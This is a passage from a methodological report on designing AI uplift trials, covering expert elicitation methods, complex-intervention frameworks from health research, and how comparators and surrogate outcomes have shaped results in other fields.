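Assurance comes from drug development, where a sponsor usually hopes to show that a treatment works, so "success" means a significant benefit. An uplift trial also succeeds if it convincingly rules out a dangerous gain, so its designers should calculate the probability of that outcome too. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each arm succeeded, a trial with 75 people per arm would have about a 96% chance of excluding a 15-point gain, meaning that its 95% interval would end below 15. At the 18.8% baseline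 the designers expected, the chance would be only about 65%. The low success rates left the trial with little power to detect a doubling, but they made it much better at ruling out a large absolute gain.

METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. Having experts spend several days on a careful prior would have cost little in comparison, and would have been worthwhile if the designers were then willing to pay for a larger trial or settle for a less ambitious question.

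### Delphi: separate answers, then revision

A show of hands in a meeting is not a good enough way to set a prior, because the most senior or confident person may decide the answer. Expert elicitation refers to structured procedures that try to prevent this. The three best-known ones differ mainly in how they combine several opinions into one.

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same question, and each replies separately, usually with a number and a reason. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary that might include the median, the middle half of the answers, and the arguments for unusually high or low ones. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much or a fixed number of rounds is over. The result is normally the final median.

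Anonymity makes it easier for a junior virologist to disagree with a famous one, and for the famous one to back down. RAND's graders gave up much of this protection in 2024 by discussing their scores openly. Even when answers are anonymous, people may move towards the median without being persuaded by an argument. The facilitator can detect this by asking for a reason with every change. If most people cite the other answers rather than an argument, their agreement adds little information.

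Delphi works well when the answer is a list or a set of rules. Specialists could use it to decide which omissions a rubric should treat as fatal, which tools the comparator arm should have, or which steps of a threat scenario a trial needs to cover. Health researchers use it to agree on the outcomes that all trials of a condition should report.

### SHELF: one distribution from a discussion

Tony O'Hagan, one of the statisticians who introduced assurance, developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) with Jeremy Oakley. SHELF is designed to produce a full probability distribution, so it suits an assurance calculation. A session on the success rate of novices without AI would run roughly as follows.

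1. The facilitator defines the quantity exactly: which novices, which tasks, how many weeks, and what counts as success. Everyone reads the same summary of the evidence and practises on an unrelated question.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible rates, then a median, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then splits each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles.
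3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves together.
4. The experts explain why they differ. One may know of a pilot that the others have not seen, or may have assumed that participants would have a written procedure.
5. The group agrees on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. Nobody has to give up a private opinion.
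6. The facilitator states what the curve implies, for example a one-in-ten chance that over a quarter of novices succeed. If that sounds wrong to the group, they adjust the curve, and the facilitator records the reasons.

Asking for the extremes first makes people consider surprising outcomes before they become attached to a central guess. This might have helped with cloning, where the designers planned for a rate three times the one observed.

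The experts should then estimate the AI arm's success rate for a given success rate without AI, because someone who is too optimistic about novices in general will probably be too optimistic about both arms. They would answer the question "If 10% succeed without AI, how many would succeed with it?" and then the same question for a baseline of, say, 30%. Their answers show how the expected gain depends on the difficulty of the task, which an assurance calculation can use directly.

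SHELF's results depend heavily on the facilitator and on which experts take part. Five experts who all work for AI developers, or who all campaign for stricter controls, can follow every step and still produce a biased curve. Publishing the individual curves alongside the final one would show outsiders how much disagreement the discussion removed.

### Cooke's method and the evidence for weighting

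Roger Cooke's classical model combines the experts' judgments with a formula instead of having the experts negotiate an answer. The analyst prepares perhaps ten or more "seed" questions on the same subject as the real one. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them before weighting the experts, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

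The analyst counts how often the true answers fall in each range. If s<sub>k</sub> is the observed share in range k, p<sub>k</sub> the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert, and N the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ s<sub>k</sub> ln(s<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k</sub>).

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as D by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow distributions, since an expert who always answered "between 0% and 100%" would never be wrong but would provide no useful information. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

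Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall in the first expert's four ranges 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, from lowest to highest, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. The second expert tends to guess too high, with counts of 4, 4, 1 and 1, and scores about 0.003. Even if the second expert's distributions were twice as informative, the first expert would have over 100 times the weight.

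This severity is an advantage if the scores measure lasting skill, but with only a few seed questions, the scores depend heavily on luck. Perfectly calibrated experts get calibration scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts were compared, one would score at least five times as high as the other about one time in five. More seed questions make it easier to identify bad experts, but the method would still give good ones unequal weights by chance.

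Weighting forecasts by past accuracy can help only if accurate people stay accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that they do to a substantial degree. Forecasters' accuracy was correlated from one study to the next, and a group of superforecasters stood out. Repeat forecasters were not more accurate in general, but a motivated panel of them was. DellaVigna and Vivalt also show how giving more weight to accurate forecasters and shrinking the predicted effects can increase an experiment's power. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts, reports that the same two adjustments, along with averaging the forecasts of even a small crowd, can improve power calculations.

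These findings support weighting experts by performance, but not Cooke's formula specifically, since they concern social science forecasts and a different way of combining them. They also suggest that designers shouldn't substitute confidence or job title for a measured record. Because luck can greatly affect the results of a short test, a sensible compromise would be to publish the equally weighted answer next to the performance-weighted one. Designers could then compare the sample sizes the two answers imply to see how much their plan depends on which experts they trust.

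Good seed questions for an uplift trial are hard to find. Questions about virology would test the wrong skill, because the panel has to predict what novices will do. Questions about pilot results the experts haven't seen, completion rates in undergraduate laboratory courses, or unpublished trials of AI on harmless tasks would come closer to testing that skill. Parry and colleagues' 12 questions could help with weighting forecasters for a future trial, but the answers all came from one trial, so they provide far fewer than 12 independent tests.

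### Errors that every expert shares

Weighting gives some experts more influence than others, so it works only if some of them are right. In the laboratory trial, all three groups overestimated how well novices with AI would do. The lowest group median was the superforecasters' 16%, so no weighted average of the medians could be lower than that, but the observed rate was 5.2%. If the true rate had been 16%, a result that low would have occurred only about three times in a thousand.

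Discussion would probably not have removed this error either, because everyone had access to the same impressive benchmark scores and nobody had seen a large group of novices try to use the models in a laboratory. A Delphi panel or SHELF group can help members share what they know, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Agreement may even make things worse by narrowing the final distribution, so that the assurance calculation leaves out the scenario that then occurs.

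Data from outside the panel can help. A pilot might have revealed how difficult cloning was, and people generally overestimate treatment effects, which is a reason to shrink expected gains. If the designers had kept the forecasters' 12% baseline but halved the expected gain from 15 percentage points to 7.5, they would have needed about 400 people per arm instead of 115. Halving is only an illustration, since the right amount of shrinkage for uplift trials is unknown.

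Shrinking forecasts is safer for planning a trial than for judging risk. If the correction is too strong, planners recruit more participants than they need, whereas a regulator could underestimate a danger. Forecasters may also begin to underestimate AI's effects as models improve. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, even though similar forecasters overestimated how much the 2025 models would help in a laboratory. A correction based on one trial could therefore be wrong for the next.

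### Choices that depend on values

Experts who agree on the facts can still want trials of different sizes because they disagree about the smallest uplift worth worrying about. Virologists and forecasters can help estimate the possible consequences of a given increase in success rates, but the threshold also depends on how much harm people are willing to risk and how much useful research they would give up to avoid it.

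Cooke's method cannot weight experts' answers about how much risk to accept, because no seed question about risk tolerance has a correct answer. Delphi can produce agreement, but a different panel might agree on something else without either panel being mistaken. SHELF's impartial observer does not help either, because two impartial people can still disagree about how to weigh a rare catastrophe against a loss that is sure to happen.

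Facilitators can keep the two kinds of question apart by asking the experts how many more people would succeed and how sure they are, then telling the government or company that will act on the trial how many participants each possible threshold would require. Whoever chooses the threshold should do so before the results are known and under their own name. If a panel of scientists chooses it, the trial report should present the threshold as the panel's preference and show how the conclusion would change under a stricter or looser one.

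## How health research develops and tests complex interventions

Health researchers have spent decades testing programmes whose effects are hard to predict, which they call *complex interventions*. They have developed tools that make designers write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated. *Framework for design and evaluation of complex interventions to improve health* (Campbell, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2000) defines a complex intervention as one "made up of various interconnecting parts" and gives specialist stroke units as an example. A stroke unit combines staff, drugs, treatment guidelines and discharge arrangements, so if its patients do better than others, it is hard to tell which part was responsible.

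*A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) lists other sources of complexity, including the range of behaviours an intervention targets, the skills people need to deliver or receive it, and how far it may vary from place to place. Its effect may also depend on the setting, so a programme that works in one town can fail or do harm in another.

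By these criteria, giving a novice an AI system is a complex intervention. The result depends on the model, the laboratory, and the novice's training and questions. Every participant also has a different conversation with the system. The health researchers did not have uplift trials in mind, so this and every other application of their methods to AI is an inference.

### The Medical Research Council framework

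The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical research, published the first version of its framework in 2000 as a discussion document. It followed the stages of drug development:

1. Theory: find evidence that the intervention might work.
2. Phase I: identify its components and how they should interact.
3. Phase II: run an exploratory trial to see whether people can deliver the intervention and will accept it, and to settle the comparator and outcomes.
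4. Phase III: run the main randomised trial.
5. Phase IV: study how the intervention performs in ordinary use.

Campbell and colleagues allowed teams to return to an earlier phase, but the comparison with drugs suggested a straight line. The MRC's 2006 revision replaced it with a cycle of development, feasibility testing, evaluation and implementation. The 2021 revision kept these four phases but lets a team start at any of them. In each phase, the team considers six core elements:

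- the context
- the programme theory, which explains how the intervention should work
- the stakeholders, meaning the people it affects and those who deliver it
- the key uncertainties
- possible refinements to the intervention
- its costs and consequences

The revision also describes four research perspectives, each with its own question. The right-hand column is an inference.

| Perspective | Question in health research | Equivalent question about uplift |
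|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does it work under ideal conditions? | How much can a fixed model without safeguards help trained users? |
| Effectiveness | Does it work in ordinary settings? | How much does it help people who use it as they normally would? |
| Theory-based | What works in which circumstances, and how? | At which steps does it help, whom, and why? |
| Systems | How do the intervention and its surroundings adapt to each other? | How do users, developers and safeguards respond to one another after release? |

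The eight-week laboratory trial combined the first two perspectives. The models ran without safety classifiers, as in an efficacy trial, but the novices used the models as they liked. The result therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what the models could contribute or predict what they would contribute in ordinary use.

The experts who advised on the 2021 revision disagreed about what an evaluation is for. Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for the development and evaluation of complex interventions*, report that some participants in a workshop of 36 wanted to abolish effect sizes and treat a better theory as a result in itself. Others insisted that an evaluation must show whether the intervention works, and warned that without a primary outcome, researchers could pick whichever outcome had improved most. The published framework is a compromise, under which it is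 not always appropriate to distinguish sharply between one primary outcome and several secondary ones. The warning seems especially relevant to uplift trials, because AI developers often test their own products.

### A school bullying trial, from pilot to result

The INCLUSIVE trial tested Learning Together, a three-year programme to reduce bullying and aggression in English secondary schools. Schools received a manual, lessons in social and emotional skills, an annual report on a survey of their students, and an outside facilitator for the first two years. Staff also learned restorative practice, in which a bully meets the victim, hears about the harm and tries to make amends. In each school, a group of at least six students and six staff used the survey report to decide what to change, so the programme differed from school to school.

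In *Initiating change locally in bullying and aggression through the school environment (INCLUSIVE)*, Bonell, Allen and colleagues (2014) planned to randomly assign 20 schools to the programme and 20 to carry on as normal, and to survey about 6,000 students at the start and after 36 months. The two primary outcomes were being bullied and behaving aggressively.

A school programme reduced bullying but not aggression, according to *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?* (Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell, 2022). Students in the programme's schools also had better mental well-being and smoked and drank less. Bullying and aggression were the trial's primary outcomes, and if the researchers had required both to improve, they would have had to call the programme a failure. But counting an improvement in either one as success makes a false positive more likely, unless researchers correct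 for testing two outcomes.

### What the tools make a team write down

A *programme theory* sets out an intervention's components, how they should produce change, and the conditions they need. The INCLUSIVE team started from a sociological theory that students who feel committed to their school are less likely to join anti-school groups and take risks. Involving students in decisions and handling conflicts fairly should build this commitment, especially among disadvantaged students, who may feel most alienated. The theory therefore predicted larger benefits for poorer students. The trial found no such difference, so at least part of the explanation was wrong.

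The designers of the eight-week laboratory trial similarly expected AI to help most with molecular cloning when they planned the study. A programme theory would also give the reason, for example that the models would identify the right pieces of DNA and novices would recognise a correct answer. Before recruiting anyone, designers could check whether the models identify the right DNA by asking them the kinds of questions novices would ask.

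A *feasibility study* tests whether the main trial can work. Its most useful feature is its *progression criteria*, which the team writes down beforehand and must meet to go ahead with the main trial. These might cover recruitment, dropouts, data collection, or whether staff can deliver the intervention. The INCLUSIVE team agreed its criteria with the funder and then ran a pilot in eight schools. The pilot met all the criteria. It was too small to show whether the programme worked, but its results did not rule out a benefit.

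Campbell and colleagues suggest also using this stage to look for a learning curve. If people get better at using an intervention over time, the main trial may need a run-in period before measurement starts. A run-in would suit uplift trials, where participants may still be learning to use the AI when the test begins.

An uplift trial could have two kinds of progression criterion. The first is that trained staff can reach every success threshold with the supplies that participants will get. The eight-week trial's original thresholds would probably have failed this test. The second is that the tasks are not too difficult for novices. If the designers had required at least three of 20 pilot novices without AI to complete the core tasks, the pilot would have met this criterion about 75% of the time at the success rate they planned for, 18.8%. At the rate they actually observed, 6.6%, it would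 have failed about 86% of the time, and they could have changed the tasks or the sample size before starting the main trial. An eight-week pilot with 20 people is expensive, but it needs only about an eighth as many people as they recruited for the main trial.

Research teams use description checklists to record what they delivered in enough detail for others to repeat it. TIDieR, a widely used checklist, has 12 items, including the materials, who provided the intervention, where, how often, how it was tailored to individuals, and any changes during the study. It also separates planned from actual delivery, because the two often differ. *Intervention description is not enough*, a study of seven trials, found that several had planned a set number of sessions with a practitioner, but the number and length of sessions people received varied enormously, in ways nobody had specified in advance.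 For an AI system, the equivalent record would cover model versions, safeguards, attached tools, training and actual use.

Researchers run a *process evaluation* alongside the trial to find out what people did with the intervention and why it had the effect it did. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) is the MRC's guidance on it. A team has to write down which records it will collect about delivery, how the intervention produces change, and the setting. In INCLUSIVE, interviews and observation suggested that the student and staff groups achieved most where senior staff led them, attended regularly and were not overwhelmed by other work.

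Process evaluations are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. A South African trial combined small loans, health education and community projects to prevent HIV. Its process evaluation concluded that the community projects had probably contributed least. But Bonell, in *Realist randomised controlled trials*, points out that this conclusion rested on the fact that staff had delivered little of the projects, which does not show what the projects could have achieved.

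The later analysis of notebooks and transcripts from the eight-week laboratory trial was in effect a process evaluation of the AI arm. If the researchers had planned it before the trial, they could have defined a "wrong choice" of DNA before anyone knew who had succeeded.

### Fixing the function and letting the form vary

Many trial designers assume that everyone in the treatment arm should get the same thing. In its 2000 document, the MRC asked for trials to provide "as close to the same intervention as possible". Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex interventions*, suggest that this uniformity may be one reason large community trials kept finding weak effects at huge cost. For example, teaching materials that suit one town may be too difficult for readers in another. Some health promoters had concluded that randomised trials were unsuitable for such work because they seemed to rule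 out local adaptation.

Hawe and colleagues propose that trials standardise the *function* of each component, meaning the step in the process of change it is supposed to bring about, and let its *form* vary. If the function of a workshop for family doctors is to teach a particular skill, one site could use a workshop and another could use individual coaching, and both would be delivering the same intervention. Researchers would judge whether a site had delivered it properly by whether its activities fitted the theory behind the intervention, so that theory has to be explicit. Hawe and colleagues warn that complexity otherwise becomes an excuse for "anything goes".

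As evidence, they cite an analysis of 500 trials of patient education, in which programmes worked better if they, for example, adapted to each patient's needs or gave feedback. This is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned programmes to have those features, and the better ones may have differed in other ways. *Improving primary care Access in Context and Theory (I-ACT trial)* describes a Scottish trial with 795 dental practices. Those in the treatment arm received feedback on their antibiotic prescribing and devised their own ways to improve it, and their prescribing improved. The trial shows that researchers can measure the effect of an intervention that takes many forms. It would have needed another arm with a standard solution to show that letting practices devise their own helped.

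An intervention's functions can also appear in the comparator arm. *Exposing the key functions of a complex intervention for shared care*, a study of a mental health trial, separates the functions that only the intervention provided from general improvements in care that local or national policy might produce anywhere. An internet-only arm has the same problem when search engines start to answer questions with AI.

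An AI assistant whose version changes mid-trial is a hard test for Hawe and colleagues' idea. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats such a change as a threat to the treatment's identity, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had seen an update increase refusals. Applying the distinction between function and form might give something like this:

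| Component | Function to keep fixed | Form that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Everyone can question an answer and upload a photograph | Lecture, practice session or individual coaching |
| Technical support | Anyone who loses access gets it back within an hour | Telephone, chat or a person in the room |
| AI model | Participants get answers to their technical questions | Version and provider |

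The idea works well for training and support, where designers can check whether each site achieved the function. For the model, it at least lets designers classify the increase in refusals as a change of treatment, because participants no longer got the answers they needed.

It works badly when the new version gives better answers. Suppose the old version often suggests the wrong DNA sequence and the new one usually suggests the right one. Both versions answer participants' questions, so the function in the table has not changed, but the new version's uplift may be much larger. An uplift trial is supposed to measure how well the model performs its function.

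Designers could add a minimum standard, such as answering 80% of a fixed set of harmless questions correctly. This would catch large changes but could miss important ones, because two versions with the same score might help novices to very different degrees.

Whether the model version counts as form therefore depends on the estimand. New versions can be part of the treatment in a trial of access to the best models on sale, but a trial that informs a decision about releasing one model needs a frozen version. Skivington and colleagues likewise say that interventions should ideally not change during an efficacy or effectiveness trial. Where changes are likely, they want teams to agree on limits beforehand and publish the reasons for any change.

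Sometimes a change to an intervention is too large for any reasonable definition of its function to cover. *Evaluating complex interventions using randomised controlled trials* (Sanders, Ellingwood and Kozman, 2023) describes a trial of university summer schools that the pandemic forced online in 2021. Campus tours became virtual, and one university sent participants pizza to replace a group dinner. The researchers continued the trial but extended the project to evaluate in-person summer schools in 2022. AI researchers could test a major new version of an AI system as a separate treatment, instead of averaging its results with those of the old version.

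### The dispute with realist evaluators

Realist evaluators want to know what works for whom, in what circumstances and how, and they think an average effect hides the answer. The best known are the criminologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley. Bonell, who disagrees with them, summarises three of their arguments.

They argue first that trials neglect theory. They say scientists should start with an idea about an underlying cause and then look for observations that would confirm or refute it, whereas a trial measures an intervention's effects without examining how it produces them. Bonell replies that random assignment does not prevent researchers from testing a theory. INCLUSIVE supports this reply, because its designers derived predictions from a sociological theory and one of those predictions failed.

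Pawson and Tilley also object to inferring a cause merely because one event regularly follows another. They prefer to explain how the intervention changes people's reasoning and behaviour, and they see no need for a control group. Bonell replies that social programmes act together with many other influences, so researchers need a comparison group that is subject to the same influences without the programme. Without one, a convincing account of how a programme worked can be completely wrong. If HIV infections fall in villages that received a programme, the villages may have been unusually determined to reduce them, or infections may have been falling back from an exceptional peak. Bonell adds that most of Pawson and Tilley's examples rely on comparison groups.

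Bonell clearly has the better case on control groups, and the same reasoning applies to transcripts of novices using AI.

The realists' best argument is their third, that an average effect can mislead policymakers when the effect varies between places. A trial in Minneapolis found that arresting people for domestic violence reduced repeat calls to the police, but later studies elsewhere had mixed results, and some found more repeat violence after arrest. Pawson and Tilley suggest that arrest deters people in communities where it brings shame and may not elsewhere. A policymaker who knew only the average could have made matters worse in some cities. Bonell accepts that it is crucial to ask why effects vary, but wants to answer that question with trials that vary the components, measure the steps between cause and effect, and take place in deliberately different settings. The example also partly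 favours trials, because comparing people who were arrested with people who weren't revealed that the effect varied.

An average can mislead in an uplift trial too. Suppose AI raises the success rate of the most careful quarter of novices by 30 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 10. The average effect is zero. A trial with 75 people per arm would have only about 19 careful novices in each. If AI raised their success rate from 20% to 50%, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase, provided the researchers had measured carefulness beforehand.

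INCLUSIVE was meant to show that researchers could answer realist questions with a trial. The team first tested whether changes in school organisation, school climate or contact with delinquent peers at 24 months explained the reduction in bullying at 36 months, and found no sign that they did. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because school climate did not improve until the 36-month measurement, too late for the test to detect.

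They then used interviews to develop more specific explanations. One was that the programme reduces bullying by giving students a sense of belonging, but only in schools that already had strong leadership, little bullying and an inclusive ethos. The survey data supported this. Bullying also fell in other schools, but belonging did not explain it.

Warren and colleagues conclude that realist trials are coherent and practical. However, the finding about belonging is less secure than the main result, because the explanation and its test came from the same trial and the researchers had not randomly assigned students' sense of belonging. The trial may also have included few schools with all three features. If each feature occurred independently in half of the 40 schools, only about five would have had all three. This supports the realists' practical objection that a single trial rarely includes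 enough different settings.

Many realists also reject the statistical methods, because these still look for regular associations between variables, and realists don't expect to find such regularity in a changing social world. Warren and colleagues concede that a trial's overall effect does not answer realist questions, but they maintain that further analyses of the trial's data can answer them with less bias than an observational study. In the MRC's consultation, respondents objected so strongly to the word "realist" that Skivington and colleagues replaced it with "theory-based". The I-ACT researchers used realist ideas to design their trial but did not call it a realist trial.

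The trialists' position is more useful for studying uplift, but a trial that reports only an average effect does little to help developers and governments predict the effect with other users, tasks or models.

### What carries over to uplift trials

Researchers can apply programme theory, progression criteria and process evaluation to uplift trials with little adaptation. Under the 2021 framework, researchers evaluating an intervention that somebody else developed, such as a government policy, should first work out how it is supposed to have its effects. Uplift researchers are in the same position when they study a commercial model. However, Skivington and colleagues want reports to set out the theory in full, and a full account of how AI might help an attacker might have to go only to an independent body.

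Other parts of the health model depend on conditions that uplift trials can't meet. INCLUSIVE followed students for three years and measured bullying directly, but no uplift trial can follow its participants to see whether they carry out an attack. Health researchers sometimes stop at an intermediate outcome, but Campbell and colleagues accept this only if clear evidence links it to the final one. For example, a trial can stop at whether doctors prescribed a drug if earlier research has shown that the drug works. Proxy tasks lack such evidence, so a better programme theory can make experts' assumptions easier to criticise but can't confirm them.

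Health researchers also consult the people an intervention is for. Students helped to run Learning Together in their schools, and people with bipolar disorder helped to shape research on their care. Researchers studying AI uplift can't involve attackers in this way. Participants can explain how they used the AI, and specialists who study past attacks can criticise the threat scenario, but neither group can speak for attackers. Researchers can also consult the officials who will use the results, and developers can advise on how their systems work. Skivington and colleagues advise recording stakeholders' conflicts of interest, which is particularly important for developers whose products are being tested.

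The other obstacle is how long trials take. INCLUSIVE's pilot began in 2011 and its main results appeared in 2018, whereas two major AI models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial. Participants in the MRC's workshop recognised that fast-changing fields such as digital health need quicker evaluation, but even a shorter trial would have difficulty keeping up with AI.

Bonell argues that a school smoking programme may become outdated as schools and students change, while the theory behind it, that influential students can spread new norms among their friends, may remain useful for longer. Uplift researchers could similarly spend years developing tasks, success thresholds and a theory of where novices get stuck, and reuse them for each new model. Developers could then check within days whether a new model still made the mistakes that had held novices back. If it didn't, they would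 need another trial to measure how much further novices got. Researchers would also need to replace the theory if AI agents began to do work that participants had previously done themselves.

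## How comparison groups and outcome measures have changed results in other fields

Health researchers have tested some treatments several times with different comparison groups, outcome measures or practitioners. Comparing these trials shows how much such choices can change the results, although the trials often differed in other ways too.

### Nurse visits to young mothers

In the Nurse-Family Partnership, an American programme, nurses visit disadvantaged first-time mothers up to 64 times between early pregnancy and the child's second birthday. Three American trials found benefits. *Effect of prenatal and infancy home visitation by nurses on pregnancy outcomes* (Kitzman, Olds and colleagues, 1997) reported fewer second pregnancies and fewer injuries to children in the Memphis trial. Trials in two countries with free public health care found neither benefit. *Effectiveness of a nurse-led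 intensive home-visitation programme for first-time teenage mothers* (Robling, Bekkers and colleagues, 2016) describes the English trial, Building Blocks, and *Effectiveness of nurse-home visiting in improving child and maternal outcomes* (Catherine, MacMillan and colleagues, 2023) describes one in British Columbia.

| | Memphis | England | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women enrolled | 1,139 | 1,645 | 739 |
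| Second pregnancy within two years, visited v comparison group | 36% v 47% | 66% v 66% | 39% v 38% |
| Harm to children, visited v comparison group | 0.43 v 0.55 treated injuries or poisonings per child | 81% v 77% had an emergency visit or hospital admission for any reason | 223 v 223 treated injuries |

If the programme had the same effect on second pregnancies in Memphis and England, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

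The comparison groups received very different care. In Memphis, women in the comparison group got free transport to prenatal appointments and developmental screening for their children, according to *Nurse home visits to low income, first time mothers*. In England, the comparison group had midwives, health visitors (public health nurses for families with young children) and often many other services. Robling, Cannings-John and colleagues (2018), in *What is usual care for teenagers expecting their first child in England?*, asked local professionals what was available and identified 161 services across the 18 sites, including supported housing and sexual health clinics. They concluded that having so many services may limit what extra home visits can achieve.

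This explanation doesn't fit the English figures for second pregnancies. If public services had already prevented the pregnancies that nurses prevented in Memphis, the English comparison group should have had few, but its rate was 66%, compared with 47% in Memphis. The English count was probably more complete, though, because researchers searched medical and abortion records as well as asking mothers. The explanation fits better in British Columbia, where the comparison group's rate was 38%. It may also fit smoking in England. Olds (2015), the programme's founder, notes that 17% of smokers quit in each English group, while most trials of counselling in pregnancy report 9% to 11%.

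Robling and colleagues doubted that usual care alone could explain their result. The comparison group had about eight more contacts with health visitors than the family-nurse group, but the family-nurse group had an average of 39 visits from a family nurse, typically lasting over an hour each.

The trials also differed in other ways. To enrol, women in Memphis needed at least two risk factors, such as being unmarried or unemployed, whereas women in England only had to be 19 or younger. The programme's developers led the American trials, each with a dozen nurses or fewer in a single area, while an independent team evaluated the work of 131 nurses in England. The American researchers also tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of their positive findings may have been due to chance. Second pregnancies also fell in Denver, though, from 41% to 29%.

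J-PAL's *Randomized Evaluation of the Nurse Family Partnership in South Carolina* describes a more recent American trial with 5,670 participants. The comparison group received the usual care under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. MIT News reports that the programme did not improve birth outcomes. But it hadn't reduced premature births or low birth weight in Memphis either, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the comparison group's care. Stronger usual care probably explains part of the difference between the American and later results, but nobody randomly assigned mothers to strong or weak usual care, so we can't tell from these trials how much.

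Olds, whose research centre receives licensing fees for the programme, also objected to the English trial's outcomes. Two of the four primary outcomes were birth weight and emergency visits, and he says the programme does not claim to affect either. The emergency measure counted an ear infection the same as a severe head injury. The visited group's higher rate might even mean that nurses had made mothers quicker to seek help. Robling and colleagues reply that representatives of the programme contributed to the advice that led to birth weight being a primary outcome, and that there was still no difference between the groups when they counted only injuries and poisonings. The second reply largely answers Olds, but an easily counted outcome can still be hard to interpret, since a rise in emergency visits could be a good or a bad sign.

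### Waiting lists in trials of psychotherapy

Researchers who test psychotherapy often put the comparison group on a waiting list to get the therapy after the trial. Others compare therapy with usual care or a placebo. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (2024) cites an earlier analysis in which people receiving usual care did better than people on waiting lists by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.45).

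That figure comes from a *network meta-analysis*, which can compare two conditions indirectly through a third:

usual care v waiting list = (therapy v waiting list) − (therapy v usual care)

If a therapy beats usual care by 0.30 standard deviations, it should beat a waiting list by about 0.59, which makes the same therapy look almost twice as effective. A trial would also need only about 45 people per arm to detect the larger effect with 80% power, compared with about 175 for the smaller one, so researchers with little money have a reason to choose the comparator that makes the treatment look more effective.

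Being put on a waiting list may harm some people in a trial. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* covers 90 studies of school programmes to prevent anxiety and depression. In studies aimed at selected groups of pupils, those offered nothing had less anxiety than those on a waiting list, by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.66). In studies that included all pupils, the type of comparison group made no clear difference. One possible reason for the harm, suggested in *How Placebo Needles Differ From Placebo Pills?*, is that people who joined a study to get a treatment are disappointed when they have to wait for it. They may also put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect to be treated soon.

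These comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial that randomised people between a waiting list and usual care, because trials with different comparators may also recruit different people. "Usual care" can mean anything from regular appointments to almost nothing. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes a review by Mohr and colleagues, which found that therapy looked most effective against a waiting list or usual care and least effective against another active treatment. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* reports that Michopoulos and colleagues analysed 123 depression studies with 12,596 participants and concluded that researchers shouldn't combine different control conditions into one group. The reviews differ on where usual care ranks, but they agree that the comparator can greatly change the apparent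 effect.

### Heart drugs that improved the wrong outcome

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. These can develop into a fatal rhythm, so doctors had a plausible reason to expect that suppressing them would save lives (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this by comparing three drugs with a placebo.

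Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that among 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months, those on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped testing these two drugs in 1989 and continued with the third in a new trial, CAST II. They ended that trial early too because more patients on the drug were dying, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

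The philosopher Bennett Holman attributes part of the mistake to drug companies' influence on the evidence, so he disputes the usual conclusion that statistics should always outrank reasoning about mechanisms. His point is a useful warning about who selects an outcome measure, but it doesn't justify the one used here. Even a disinterested expert could have found the mechanism convincing, and only a trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs were dangerous.

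Extra beats were a *surrogate outcome*, one that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, two people with the same surrogate result must have the same chance of the true outcome, whichever treatment they received. This failed in CAST, where the patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats but more deaths. A simple way to see what can go wrong is to split the treatment's effect into two parts:

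effect on T = (effect on S × effect of S on T) + effect on T by other routes

Suppose 10% of untreated patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 5% of those with few. If the beats cause the additional deaths, a drug that suppresses them might halve the death rate. If the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them changes nothing, and 10% still die. If the drug also causes a fatal rhythm in a further 8%, 18% die. The correlation between extra beats and death in untreated patients would be the same in all three cases, so doctors can't use it to tell which one they face.

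Comparing many trials gives better evidence, because it can show whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true outcome. Those trials have to measure the true outcome, and the pattern may still not hold for a treatment that works in a new way.

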